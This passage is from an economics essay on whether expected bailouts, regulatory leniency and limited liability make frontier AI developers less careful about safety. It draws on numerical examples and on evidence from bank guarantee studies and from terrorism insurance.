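Because of the value effect, a protected developer might take more care than an unprotected one. State support can give a company more to lose by bringing in government contracts, lowering the cost of raising money, or helping it survive bad years. Economists have studied this effect in banks, but it has no clear advocate in the debate about AI developers.

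The closest parallel in the AI literature is Trout's use of Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which the fear of losing future profits can make a company more careful. Those expected profits can account for much of an AI company's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, according to Trout, although its 2024 revenue was only $3.7 billion and its assets consisted mostly of intangibles and skilled staff.

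In the earlier formula, the developer accepts an accident probability of 1 divided by the loss it expects to bear, in billions of dollars. An unprotected developer with $200 billion to lose accepts a 0.5% probability and spends $2.30 billion on safety. If state support raises what it has to lose to $250 billion, and it expects the state to spare it 10% of the loss after an accident, it expects to bear $225 billion. It then spends $2.42 billion on safety and the probability of an accident falls to 0.44%, so protection makes the developer slightly safer.

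The value effect dominates when the developer's potential loss grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of the loss that it expects to escape. The required growth is small if the developer expects only a little help after an accident, but soon becomes implausibly large as it expects more.

| Share of the loss the developer expects to escape | Potential loss at which care stays the same ($bn) | Rise from $200bn |
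|---|---|---|
| 10% | 222 | 11% |
| 25% | 267 | 33% |
| 50% | 400 | 100% |
| 75% | 800 | 300% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 900% |

The effect of state support on a developer's care depends largely on whether the developer would keep its privileges after an accident. Suppose the original $200 billion consists of $50 billion in damages and $150 billion in lost future profits, and state support adds another $50 billion to those profits. If the developer is sure that the government would shut it down after an accident, it stands to lose $250 billion and accepts a 0.4% probability of an accident. If it sees a 25% chance that the government would let it stay in business and keep its profits, its expected loss is $200 billion, the same as without support, so it takes the same care. If it sees a 50% chance, its expected loss falls to $150 billion and it accepts a 0.67% probability, which is higher than it would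 accept without support.

The effect is therefore strongest for support that a company receives in ordinary times and would lose by causing harm, such as a government contract that officials would cancel after a serious accident. A promise to save the company whatever the cause of its failure makes its future more valuable but also protects that value from accidents, and the second effect can easily be larger.

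Some indirect evidence suggests that financially secure companies are safer. Trout cites studies finding that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. This would fit the idea that companies with less to lose take less care, but he notes that it also fits other explanations, such as companies in trouble not having the money for safety measures.

A more valuable future may also make a developer more impatient. If protection increases the leading company's profits, each month of testing puts more money at risk. Suppose the developer expects to bear $225 billion, as in the earlier example, but the higher cost of delay makes each unit of care 20% more expensive. The developer would then accept an accident probability of 1.2 / 225, or 0.53%, which is higher than the 0.5% it accepted without protection. In this example, protection makes the developer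 more careful only if the cost of care rises by less than 12.5%, the increase in the loss it expects to bear. Trout suspects that many AI startups worry more about falling behind their competitors than about rare liabilities, and for such companies, extra value could easily become another reason to hurry.

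## The case that competition and limited liability matter more

Trout thinks frontier developers would take too little care over other people's safety even if every government convinced them that it would never help them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives five reasons why legal liability does not make them careful enough, none of them state protection. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research benefits rivals who didn't pay for it. One company's accident would hurt the whole industry, a large enough catastrophe would leave a developer unable to pay its victims, and young companies tend to neglect rare disasters.

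People who hold this view can fully accept the charity-hazard argument. They think expected protection makes developers somewhat less careful, but that developers would take too little care even without it, so a government that focused on ruling out bailouts would be tackling the smaller problem. Trout's selection of failures may understate the role of protection, because he was looking for ones that insurance could correct and he works in AI insurance. His longer article does describe charity hazard in the industry as growing.

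### Pressures that would remain without state protection

Frontier developers spend heavily because they expect an enormous market, and some of their leaders think that whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) first will decide humanity's future. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, roughly one and a half times its revenue, according to Trout. He doesn't claim that a race always reduces spending on safety. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so companies have a commercial reason to fix that problem. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers and takes staff and computing power away from building a more capable model.

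As evidence, Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% said that safety research should have more priority. When the researchers asked a version of the question whose examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, just as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that companies particularly neglect catastrophic risks. But the survey can't show how much of this neglect comes from the race, since experts would presumably give the same answers if expected protection were the cause.

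Developers also have to pay for safety research in advance, and rivals can often copy the results. Suppose a new way of testing models would cost $1 billion to develop and would cut expected accident losses by $350 million for each of five developers. Together they would save $1.75 billion, but none would spend $1 billion to save $350 million. Trout thinks this problem is worst for exploratory work, such as the search for new kinds of AI system with safety guarantees.

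The industry's shared reputation gives each developer a reason to free-ride on the caution of others, as the previous section explained. Trout adds that a dangerous system could be released even if every developer cared only about the public good, because each judges for itself whether a system is safe and a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 23% with five developers and 40% with ten. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

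Overconfidence makes such mistakes more likely. Trout cites research finding that start-up founders are unusually optimistic and willing to take risks, and he notes that venture capital rewards gambles with large payoffs. The company that moves fastest is also likely to underestimate the danger most, and its founders may continue to do so if accidents are too rare to correct their beliefs.

In the formula from earlier sections, an unprotected developer with $200 billion to lose spends $2.30 billion on safety and accepts a 0.5% chance of an accident. If its founder underestimates the danger by a factor of five, the developer spends $0.69 billion and the true probability is 2.5%. If the founder underestimates it by a factor of ten, the developer spends nothing. A government could not make this founder more careful by promising never to help, because the founder doesn't expect to need help.

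### The judgment-proof problem

A company with only $200 billion to lose will take no more care to prevent a $2 trillion accident than a $200 billion one, even though a court could order it to pay the full $2 trillion. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and the economist Steven Shavell is closely associated with its study. Trout reports strong evidence of it from studies of environmental damage.

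A company that could not pay in full for an accident does have one extra reason to be careful. After an accident, its creditors and victims would take everything it had left, so it would have lost any money it spent on safety anyway. This makes care slightly cheaper than it looks, but Shavell points out that the effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. With a 0.5% chance of an accident, a dollar of care effectively costs 99.5 cents.

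Suppose an accident would cost society $2,000 billion, including $200 billion lost by the developer. Under the formula, the best choice for society is to spend $4.61 billion on safety and accept a 0.05% chance of an accident. The developer weighs safety spending only against its own $200 billion loss, so it spends $2.30 billion and accepts a 0.5% chance. If it also expects the state to spare it half of that loss, it accepts a 1% chance. Protection therefore doubles a risk that limited liability had already raised tenfold.

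Whether this describes real developers depends on how much they could pay. Trout asks which of them could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have no trouble, since each has assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions.

Start-ups were much weaker when Trout looked at them in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024, by one estimate. Their assets were mostly staff, who could leave, and software and know-how, which would be hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout thought both companies might raise the $20 billion from investors, but that OpenAI's backers might instead rush to sell their shares and push the company into bankruptcy. He considered xAI safer, partly because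 Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. But under limited liability, Musk would not ordinarily have to pay xAI's victims himself.

On figures from late 2026, the two largest start-ups could absorb a $20 billion liability much more easily. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (September 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The revenue figures come from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), which covered Anthropic's position at the end of July. If these reports are right, $20 billion is about 1.4% of OpenAI's value, compared with nearly 7% in March 2025, and less than four months' revenue for either company. OpenAI could cover it with a single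 funding round if investors were still willing to buy shares after the accident. Smaller developers may still be in danger. Trout put the value of the French company Mistral at about $6 billion in 2025, less than a third of the liability.

But the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers can cover, and an AI accident could cost much more. Trout's own comparisons include the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A developer worth $1.4 trillion could pay for less than 9% of the damage from an accident on the scale of the pandemic, even if it could turn its entire value into cash.

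Trout concludes that other pressures matter more than judgment-proofness, the inability to pay full damages. This surprised him because he had previously argued the opposite. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently. His conclusion is reasonable for accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars. But even the richest developers are judgment-proof for accidents that cost trillions, so limited liability could make them much less careful about those.

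### Two reasons to fear bankruptcy

In Evans and Gilpatric's model, how much care a company takes depends on whether it mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident or from poor profits. If the main fear is bankruptcy from poor profits, Trout reports, the company spends even less on care than the judgment-proof argument predicts.

Suppose a start-up is worth $200 billion to its owners if it survives and nothing if it fails. An extra round of safety testing would cost $1 billion and delay its next product. The delay would add 2 percentage points to the chance that investors abandon the company, an expected loss of $4 billion. The testing would cut the chance of an accident that destroys the company by 1 percentage point, an expected gain of $2 billion.

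| What the state guarantees | Expected cost of testing ($bn) | Expected gain to owners ($bn) | Does the start-up test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | No |
| Survival after poor profits | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Survival after poor profits or an accident | 1 | 0 | No |

The start-up runs the tests only if it has a guarantee that covers poor profits and nothing else. This is the best argument that some state protection could improve safety, and it might well apply to AI start-ups that worry more about falling behind than about accidents.

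Evidence from other industries supports part of this case. *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills* (Cohn and Deryugina, 2018) found that US companies have more spills when their cash flow is low in the same year or was low in earlier years. Spills did not predict lower cash flow in later years, which makes it less likely that they caused the shortage of money. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed companies' finances, spills rose after companies lost resources and fell after they gained them. Oil and chemical spills are quite different from AI accidents, but safety work at an AI company also competes with other projects for money.

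Fear of liability may do less than expected to make developers careful. *Growing Out of Trouble?* (Gormley and Matsa, 2010) examines companies that faced new liability risks because their workers had been exposed to chemicals newly identified as carcinogens. The companies, particularly those with weak finances, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that brought in plenty of cash. Diversifying probably made bankruptcy less likely, and might also have protected managers' jobs. Care could not have undone past exposure, so these companies had less reason to take care than an AI developer deciding whether to release a model. Even so, a developer that feared a lawsuit might respond by building up its other businesses.

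A government might also struggle to offer only the helpful guarantee. If customers left after an accident and the company then ran out of money, officials would have to decide whether the accident or poor profits had caused the failure. Evans and Gilpatric's model is also limited because they had pollution in mind and assumed that a company's possible profits cluster around one typical level. They acknowledge that a company launching a major new product might instead either succeed spectacularly or fail, which describes many AI start-ups. Trout thinks their main conclusions still hold in that case, although care may rise and fall unevenly as a company becomes richer.

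### When more money makes a race safer

State support gives a developer more to spend. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how developers use extra resources when they are competing to build AGI. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows it down. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that companies see enormous value in winning and that an unsafe system could cause an existential catastrophe.

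If a fixed amount of resources is spread among more companies, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, building AGI has a negative expected payoff, but the companies keep racing because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they stopped.

Giving every company more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of competitors is below the same critical number, because companies put enough of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, it makes a catastrophe more likely. In an interview with the university, Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

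The model suggests that the same rescue payment could improve or reduce safety, depending on the state of the industry. Money for one of three developers might fund more safety work. But if the company would otherwise have closed or merged with a rival, the rescue also prevents a reduction in competitors that would have made everyone more careful. This harm doesn't require moral hazard, because it would occur even if no developer expected the rescue.

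The model is theoretical, and it assumes a company can freely move money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. Its result also depends on the critical number of developers. Without an estimate of that number for the real industry, nobody can say whether five major American developers are few enough for extra money to help.

### Fear of a backlash

Trout also thinks developers may expect punishment after a disaster. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements even in countries that had not had a major accident, such as Germany and Switzerland. He thinks a comparable AI accident could make investment collapse across the industry. Expecting a backlash rules out expecting a bailout only "to an extent", in his words, because a government could keep a company alive and still regulate it harshly.

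In an earlier example, a developer expected to escape half of a $200 billion loss, but a backlash that doubled the loss cancelled out this benefit. A developer might doubt that the backlash would come, however. If it sees a 25% chance of losing $400 billion and otherwise expects the state to spare it the whole loss, its expected loss is $100 billion. It then accepts twice the probability of an accident that it would if it expected neither a backlash nor state protection.

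This example assumes that the company would still have something to lose in a backlash. If the damages alone would bankrupt it, its owners have little more to lose from strict new rules, which would mostly hurt its rivals. Fear of a backlash should therefore do most to deter developers from risking accidents whose damages they could pay. For the largest catastrophes, limited liability weakens the threat of a backlash as well as the threat of damages.

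### How the pressures combine

Defenders of the moral hazard argument can accept that every pressure described here is real and still think protection matters a great deal, because the effects can multiply. The table compares protection with limited liability, using the earlier example of an accident that costs society $2,000 billion. Protection again means the developer expects to escape half of whatever it would otherwise lose.

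| Conditions | Loss the developer expects to bear ($bn) | Safety spending ($bn) | Probability of an accident | Expected cost of accidents to society ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no protection | 2,000 | 4.61 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Full liability, protection | 1,000 | 3.91 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Limited liability, no protection | 200 | 2.30 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Limited liability, protection | 100 | 1.61 | 1% | 20 |

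Protection doubles the expected cost in both cases. It adds $1 billion for a developer with full liability and $10 billion for one with limited liability, slightly more than limited liability adds without protection. Limited liability is still the larger problem in this example. When a developer has both, removing limited liability would cut the expected cost to $2 billion, while removing protection would cut it only to $10 billion. But a government that could not change limited liability would have more reason to worry about protection.

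A race between developers can also multiply the risk. If the cost of delay makes precautions three times as expensive, a developer with $200 billion to lose would accept a 1.5% chance of an accident without state protection and 3% with it.

Protection could also make developers less willing to work together on shared problems. In the testing example, a $1 billion project would save each of five developers $350 million in expected losses, so they would gain by sharing the cost. If each expected to escape half its losses, the project would save them only $875 million in total and would no longer be worthwhile.

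After Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout reports the argument that such self-regulation lasts only while companies fear stricter government rules. If AI developers expect the government to be lenient, they have less reason to create a similar organization.

However, the effects do not always multiply. A law that capped damages at $1 trillion would not change the behaviour of a company that could never pay more than $200 billion. If the race made care ten times as expensive, the developer in the formula would spend nothing on safety with or without protection. Protection can only reduce the care that developers would otherwise choose, so it matters most if they still do a lot of safety work that neither customers nor regulators require.

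## What state guarantees did to risk-taking in banking and insurance

Most of the evidence on how much state protection reduces caution comes from banks, which have had state guarantees for decades and lose money often enough for researchers to measure the losses. It is hard to tell whether protection causes risk-taking, because governments usually help banks during a crisis, when banks look risky whether or not the help made them reckless. The best studies therefore use changes in protection that had little to do with how risky the banks already were.

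### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Public guarantees once protected Germany's savings banks, which are fairly small lenders owned by local governments. Commercial banks complained that this gave savings banks an unfair advantage, the European Union went to court over it in 2000, and a decision in July 2001 ended the guarantees. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) treats the decision as a natural experiment because a court case, not a banking crisis, forced the change.

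The study used the accounts of about 88,000 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. It calculated a credit score for each customer from five accounting ratios, such as profits to assets, with higher scores for safer businesses. After the guarantees ended, the average score rose by 7.7%, the average loan shrank by 17.5%, and borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest. The savings banks became choosier mainly about new customers, whose average score rose by 0.49, compared with 0.13 for existing ones. Banks that had lent to the weakest businesses under the guarantees changed the most.

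The risk estimates are more robust than the interest estimate. In another draft, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, the credit score rises by 7.5% and loans shrink by 17.2%, but interest rises by only 0.46 percentage points.

German banks in general might have grown more cautious after 2001, so Gropp and colleagues also compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. The table's measure of distance from insolvency combines a bank's profits, its capital and how much its profits vary.

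| Measure | Savings banks, before | Savings banks, after | Other banks, before | Other banks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (log scale, higher is safer) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Variability of return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Extra interest on the bank's bonds, in the weeks around the decision | 0.45% | 0.51% | 1.08% | 1.06% |

The savings banks became safer while the other banks became riskier, and the two groups ended up close together. More than half of the savings banks' relative improvement in distance from insolvency came from the other banks getting worse. Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 probably explains some of that decline. The other banks may also have taken on some of the weak businesses that savings banks turned away. If so, the comparison counts those loans twice, and risky lending in Germany as a whole fell by less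 than the table suggests.

Savings banks could still issue guaranteed debt until 2005, as long as they repaid it by the end of 2015, and they kept a mutual support fund that could help members in trouble. Both probably also made the measured effect smaller. In December 2003 the fund announced that riskier banks would have to pay higher contributions, which might have made them more careful, but Gropp and colleagues found that lending had already become safer between 2001 and 2003.

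### Banks that expected a rescue

The German guarantees were formal promises, but an AI developer would probably have to guess what the state would do. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, tried to measure the effect of such guesses using official records for all 3,517 German banks that operated between 1995 and 2006. In an average year, 8% of banks were in distress, meaning that supervisors thought they could not survive without support. About three-quarters of these banks received new capital, and the rest had to merge with healthier ones.

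Dam and Koetter estimated each bank's chance of being rescued if it got into distress, based on its finances and local conditions. Rescues were rarer around state elections and more common in states where earlier rescues had been common. They then tested whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into distress more often than otherwise similar banks. Elections are useful for this test because they presumably affect the willingness to rescue a bank without directly affecting how it lends.

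The chance of rescue was 37.8% for banks one standard deviation below the average and 89.4% for banks one standard deviation above it. Going from the lower chance to the higher raised the probability of distress from about 6.2% to 9.9%. Dam and Koetter reported a rise from 6.6% to 9.4% in the version of their paper published in 2012.

This effect is considerable, but smaller than the formula in earlier sections would predict. Dam and Koetter's model of a bank has much the same structure as that formula, because the bank loses its future value only if it gets into distress and nobody rescues it. Raising the chance of rescue from 37.8% to 68.9% therefore halves the bank's expected loss from distress, which under the formula should double the probability of distress. Dam and Koetter estimate that the probability rises from about 6.2% to 8.4%, or by a little over a third. Supervisors may have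 prevented banks from taking as much risk as they wanted, or managers may have feared for their jobs even if their bank would survive. The numerical examples in earlier sections may therefore overstate how strongly companies react to protection, although nobody has measured this for AI developers.

Dam and Koetter studied rescues paid for by insurance funds run by associations of banks, and left out government bailouts. Banks that pay for each other's rescues have more reason to watch one another than taxpayers have to watch banks, so state money might have had a larger effect. The measure of distress is also questionable, because the institutions that decided on rescues helped decide which banks were in distress. A region that rescued banks readily might also have declared them distressed sooner. Dam and Koetter partly address this by showing that banks with better rescue prospects also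 had more bad loans and were closer to insolvency, but they found no effect on core capital ratios.

*Do “Too-Big-to-Fail” Banks Take On More Risk?* (2014) used ratings of how much government help each bank could expect. When the rating rose by one notch, the average bank's share of impaired loans, which borrowers are unlikely to repay in full, rose by about 8%. The effect grew over time and was still present two years later. It also appeared among US banks alone.

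Dam and Koetter also found that supervisors' measures aimed directly at a bank's managers weakened the link between expected rescue and risk, and that penalties weakened it less. Warnings and restrictions on a bank's business may have made banks safer in general, but they did not stop banks from taking more risk when they expected a rescue.

### American banks approved for rescue money

In October 2008, the US Treasury began buying shares in banks through the Capital Purchase Program, which eventually invested $205 billion in 707 institutions. Banks had to apply, and some were refused. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compares approved banks with refused banks that had similar finances. Of the 521 listed institutions in the study, 416 applied and 329 were approved.

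The approved banks looked safer because their main capital ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its assets adjusted for risk, rose by 13.6% relative to refused banks. However, their risk of default, measured by distance from insolvency, rose by 21.4%. They approved more mortgages that were large compared with the borrower's income, lent more to companies with unstable cash flows, and replaced safe securities such as Treasury bonds with riskier ones. The total amount they lent hardly changed.

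The capital ratio did not reflect this because the rules treated very different loans as equally risky. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of mortgages and $500 million of capital. The rules counted every mortgage at half its value, so the bank has $5 billion of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 10%. The government adds $150 million of capital, which the bank uses to replace some of its borrowing, and the ratio rises to 13%. The bank then swaps $2 billion of safe mortgages for risky ones. If it loses 0.5% a year on safe mortgages and 3% on risky ones, its expected losses double from $50 million to $100 million a year, while its ratio stays at 13%.

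Duchin and Sosyura also looked at 51 banks that won approval but turned the money down, for reasons such as already having enough capital. These banks increased their risk about as much as those that took the money, which suggests that banks were responding to the sign that the government would support them rather than to the cash or its conditions. But with only 51 such banks, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

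Duchin and Sosyura call moral hazard only a likely contributor among several causes. The Treasury may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. To address this, they repeated their tests using banks' local connections to members of the congressional finance committees, which affected approval, and got similar results. Refused banks also had a reason to cut back once they learned that the government wouldn't help, and their share of risky mortgages did fall. The 21.4% gap therefore combines the effect of gaining protection with the effect of being refused it. The study also covers only two years after the rescue, during an unusual crisis.

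A survey of 57 banks by Black and Hazelwood, cited by Duchin and Sosyura, found that most rescued banks moved towards loans that their own internal ratings classed as riskier, but the smallest did not. *Risky business*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, reports that Del Viva and colleagues tested the effect of bailouts over the period from 1980 to 2014. They concluded that bailouts encourage the banks that receive them to take risks, and warned that bank shares should not resemble lotteries.

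Rescues also affected the market as a whole. Hett and Schmidt studied how closely the price of a company's debt followed the price of its shares. Lenders who expect to lose money in a bankruptcy should react to news that hurts shareholders, especially at risky companies. This reaction weakened after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed that September. Lehman's failure did not make lenders more watchful, presumably because governments quickly rescued so many other large banks. The reaction weakened most at investment banks and other large financial institutions, and they found nothing comparable at non-financial companies.

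### When protection makes banks more careful

The value effect works in the opposite direction, because protection gives a company more to lose. Gropp and colleagues credit the economist Michael Keeley with first making this argument about banks, in 1990, and some of the German evidence supports him. Savings banks lent to riskier customers in regions with more competition, which would have reduced their profits. Germany's Landesbanken, larger state-owned banks that lost the same guarantee in 2001, also lost part of their future value, according to Hainz, an economist at the ifo Institute. Their credit ratings fell and they paid more to borrow.

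The value effect alone would have made the savings banks take more risk after they lost their guarantee, but they took less. Moral hazard therefore outweighed any value effect.

In *Bank Bailouts: Moral Hazard vs. Value Effect* (2003), Tito Cordella and Eduardo Levy Yeyati described a rescue policy that could reduce risk-taking. According to Duchin and Sosyura, it works when the authorities choose which banks to rescue after a shock to the whole economy. Suppose a bank earns $1 billion a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that a recession destroys it and a 2% chance that its own bad decisions do. At a 5% interest rate, its future earnings are worth roughly $1 billion divided by 12% (the interest rate plus both risks), or $8.3 billion. If the state promises to save it from recessions only, the divisor falls to 7% and the value rises to $14.3 billion. Because the state won't rescue the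 bank from its own mistakes, it now has 71% more to lose by making them.

The rescue of 2008 seems to meet these conditions, but banks approved for aid became riskier. Duchin and Sosyura found that these banks mostly bought assets that do badly when the whole economy does badly. Although a bank cannot cause a recession, it can choose how exposed it is to one, so a promise of rescue limited to recessions still rewards some kinds of risk. The finding also fits the idea of collective moral hazard.

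The effect on risk also depends on the type of help. Duchin and Sosyura cite work by Berger and colleagues, who found that the weakest German banks generally took less risk after the authorities imposed capital injections on them. This doesn't contradict Dam and Koetter, because banks may take more risk when they expect a rescue and less after one, while supervisors are watching them closely. In the United States, by contrast, banks learned from being approved for help that the authorities thought them healthy or important enough to support.

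Gropp and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that protected banks tend to take more risk, but that the evidence is far from clear. One study they cite found that state-owned banks were no riskier than private ones. Another found that state ownership had no reliable effect on the stability of a country's banks once the researchers accounted for regulation and supervision.

### Terrorism insurance

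Research on terrorism insurance is useful because it concerns rare, very large losses. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government insures the insurers. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance*, note that insurers get this cover free, up to an industry-wide loss of $100 billion.

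Insurers normally diversify, meaning they avoid holding too many policies that could all produce claims at once. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared how insurers diversified their terrorism policies, which have federal backing, and their ordinary property policies, using data on hundreds of commercial customers. They found that the government's involvement reduced diversification and made insurers less concerned about having cash available for claims when deciding how much cover to sell.

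Some of the difference might have nothing to do with the state. Terrorists choose their targets, and the businesses that want terrorism cover may cluster in a few large cities regardless of who pays the claims. The study also measures only insurers' conduct, so it cannot show whether the building owners they insure spent less on guards or barriers.

### What carries over to AI developers

The bank studies measure bad loans, volatile profits and insolvency, which are common and mostly hurt people who did business with the bank. None measures a rare harm to outsiders, such as a cyberattack carried out with a company's AI model. A bank that relaxes its lending standards usually sees the consequences in its accounts within a few years, but AI accidents would probably be too rare for researchers to detect even a doubling of the risk from accident records. If five developers each release one model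 a year, a 1% chance of disaster per release would produce an accident about once every 20 years, and a 0.5% chance about once every 40.

Banks can also price the risks in these studies. When the German savings banks lost their guarantee, they could turn away the weakest customers and charge the others more because they had every borrower's accounts. A developer has no comparable measure of the chance that a model will help someone commit mass murder. Even if it lost its protection and wanted to be more careful, it might not know which precautions to add.

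The weakening of market discipline by lenders probably applies least to AI developers, because they raise much of their money from shareholders. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable weakening at non-financial companies, but that result isn't conclusive. The rescues of 2008 mostly went to financial firms, so lenders to other companies had less reason to expect help. Politicians might treat an AI developer more like a bank if they regarded it as strategically vital. The studies also provide little evidence about forbearance, such as the leniency US regulators showed to failing savings institutions in the 1980s.

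The evidence that companies respond to expectations is more relevant because it doesn't depend on the kind of loss at stake. German banks took more risk when a rescue seemed likely, and American banks took more risk after being approved for government money they never accepted. An AI developer might likewise respond to signs of official favour without receiving any money, if it expected the favour to continue after an accident. Dam and Koetter's finding about managers probably applies too, since managers decide how long to test a model and could still be careless if they expected to keep their jobs after a rescue.

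Duchin and Sosyura's finding about capital ratios is probably the most useful. It requires only that officials watch a few measures, that those measures miss some of the risk, and that the company knows what they miss. This could be true of AI, since a developer can pass the required tests while cutting precautions that outsiders cannot see. If officials took the test scores as proof that the developer was careful, it would look safer as it became more dangerous. Its hidden risks might not show up until a disaster, whereas the approved banks' hidden risks showed up fairly soon, when their losses on bad loans rose by 6.2% more than those of banks refused aid.

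In their terrorism study, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky could look for this problem without waiting for another attack, because they examined how insurers spread their policies. Researchers could similarly look for it among AI developers before any disaster by comparing how much developers spend on precautions, how long they test and how often they act on warnings, if they could get the data.

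## Whether expected leniency weakens safety more than expected rescue

The bank studies mostly concern rescue, but a frontier developer may gain more from leniency. A company needs a rescue only if it is about to collapse, whereas officials continually decide whether to enforce their rules and whether to write new ones.

| | Rescue | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| Event that triggers it | The company cannot pay its bills | The company breaks a rule, or officials consider writing one |
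| How often it arises | Perhaps once in the company's life | Every month, or at every release |
| Who pays | Mostly taxpayers | Mostly the people whom the rule would have protected |
| What shareholders lose | Often much of their investment | Usually nothing |
| How visible it is | Usually public | Often hidden |

Rescues tend to come with painful terms. Congress offered to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of Chrysler's debts only if the company found at least $1.43 billion elsewhere. Block notes that much of this was to come from concessions by its banks, workers, suppliers and dealers. Managers sometimes do better than everyone else in a rescue. The Open Markets Institute reports that General Motors' chief executive left with $20 million in March 2009, after the company had accepted more than $17 billion of public money. He still left his job, whereas a manager whom officials never investigate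 keeps his.

The public often never learns about forbearance, but the company usually does. It knows which rules it has broken and that nobody has called.

### Small penalties and large disasters

Leniency can be worth more to a developer than a rescue because it applies much more often. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion sees a 30% chance each year of a $5 billion penalty for breaking safety rules, an expected cost of $1.5 billion a year. If it expects officials to waive 80% of that, their leniency is worth $1.2 billion a year. The developer also sees a 0.5% chance each year of an accident that destroys the company, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The prospect of a rescue that would save half the company's value is therefore worth $0.5 billion a year.

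These penalties are larger than most developers face. The EU AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. OpenAI claimed revenue of $13 billion for 2025, according to the Open Markets Institute, so the cap on a fine in 2026 would be about $390 million. If its revenue for a full year were $70 billion, close to its reported annual rate in September 2026, the cap would be $2.1 billion. A $5 billion fine would require turnover of about $167 billion, which Alphabet has but is beyond any of the start-ups.

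| Size of the penalty ($bn) | Yearly value of 80% leniency ($bn) | Yearly value of a rescue that saves half the company ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

On fines alone, then, leniency beats rescue only for very large companies or under much harsher laws than the EU's.

The comparison also leaves out whether more care would have avoided the cost. Suppose a $600 million round of testing would cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion penalty from 30% to 20%, and the chance of a company-destroying accident from 0.5% to 0.3%. An unprotected developer would save $500 million in expected penalties and $400 million in expected accident losses, so it would run the tests. The tests would still save $700 million for a developer that expects the rescue, so it would run them too, but one that expects the leniency would save only $500 million and skip them.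 With fines capped at $390 million, the tests would save just $439 million, so the developer would skip them even if it expected full enforcement.

This argument assumes that the rules punish carelessness about serious accidents, but not all of them do. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and waiving a fine for a poor summary would hardly make a model more dangerous.

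### Orders to stop a release

A rich company may choose to break a rule and pay the fine. If releasing a model three months early would earn $8 billion, a developer certain to be fined $2.1 billion would still come out $5.9 billion ahead. An order to hold the model back for those three months would cost it the whole $8 billion. If the developer saw a 30% chance of such an order, the expected cost would be $2.4 billion, and 80% leniency would reduce that by $1.9 billion. That is nearly four times what the same leniency would save on an equally likely fine.

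An order to keep a model off the market also restrains companies that fines don't deter. A judgment-proof start-up has little to fear from a penalty it could never pay, and an overconfident founder ignores a disaster he thinks impossible, but neither can sell a model the state has blocked. Leniency about orders therefore removes one of the few restraints that doesn't depend on the company's finances or its beliefs about risk.

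Officials may find this kind of leniency especially tempting because the lost revenue and angry customers from a blocked release are easier to see than an accident that didn't happen. They may also lack the evidence to justify an order, since the developer knows far more about its model than they do. A developer that has got away with several releases can't easily tell whether officials were lenient or ignorant, and its incentives are the same either way.

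Orders also have limits. The EU Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the fine for refusing is subject to the same 3% cap. For a determined company, the main deterrents would be the fine and the embarrassment of open defiance.

### The savings institutions that stayed open

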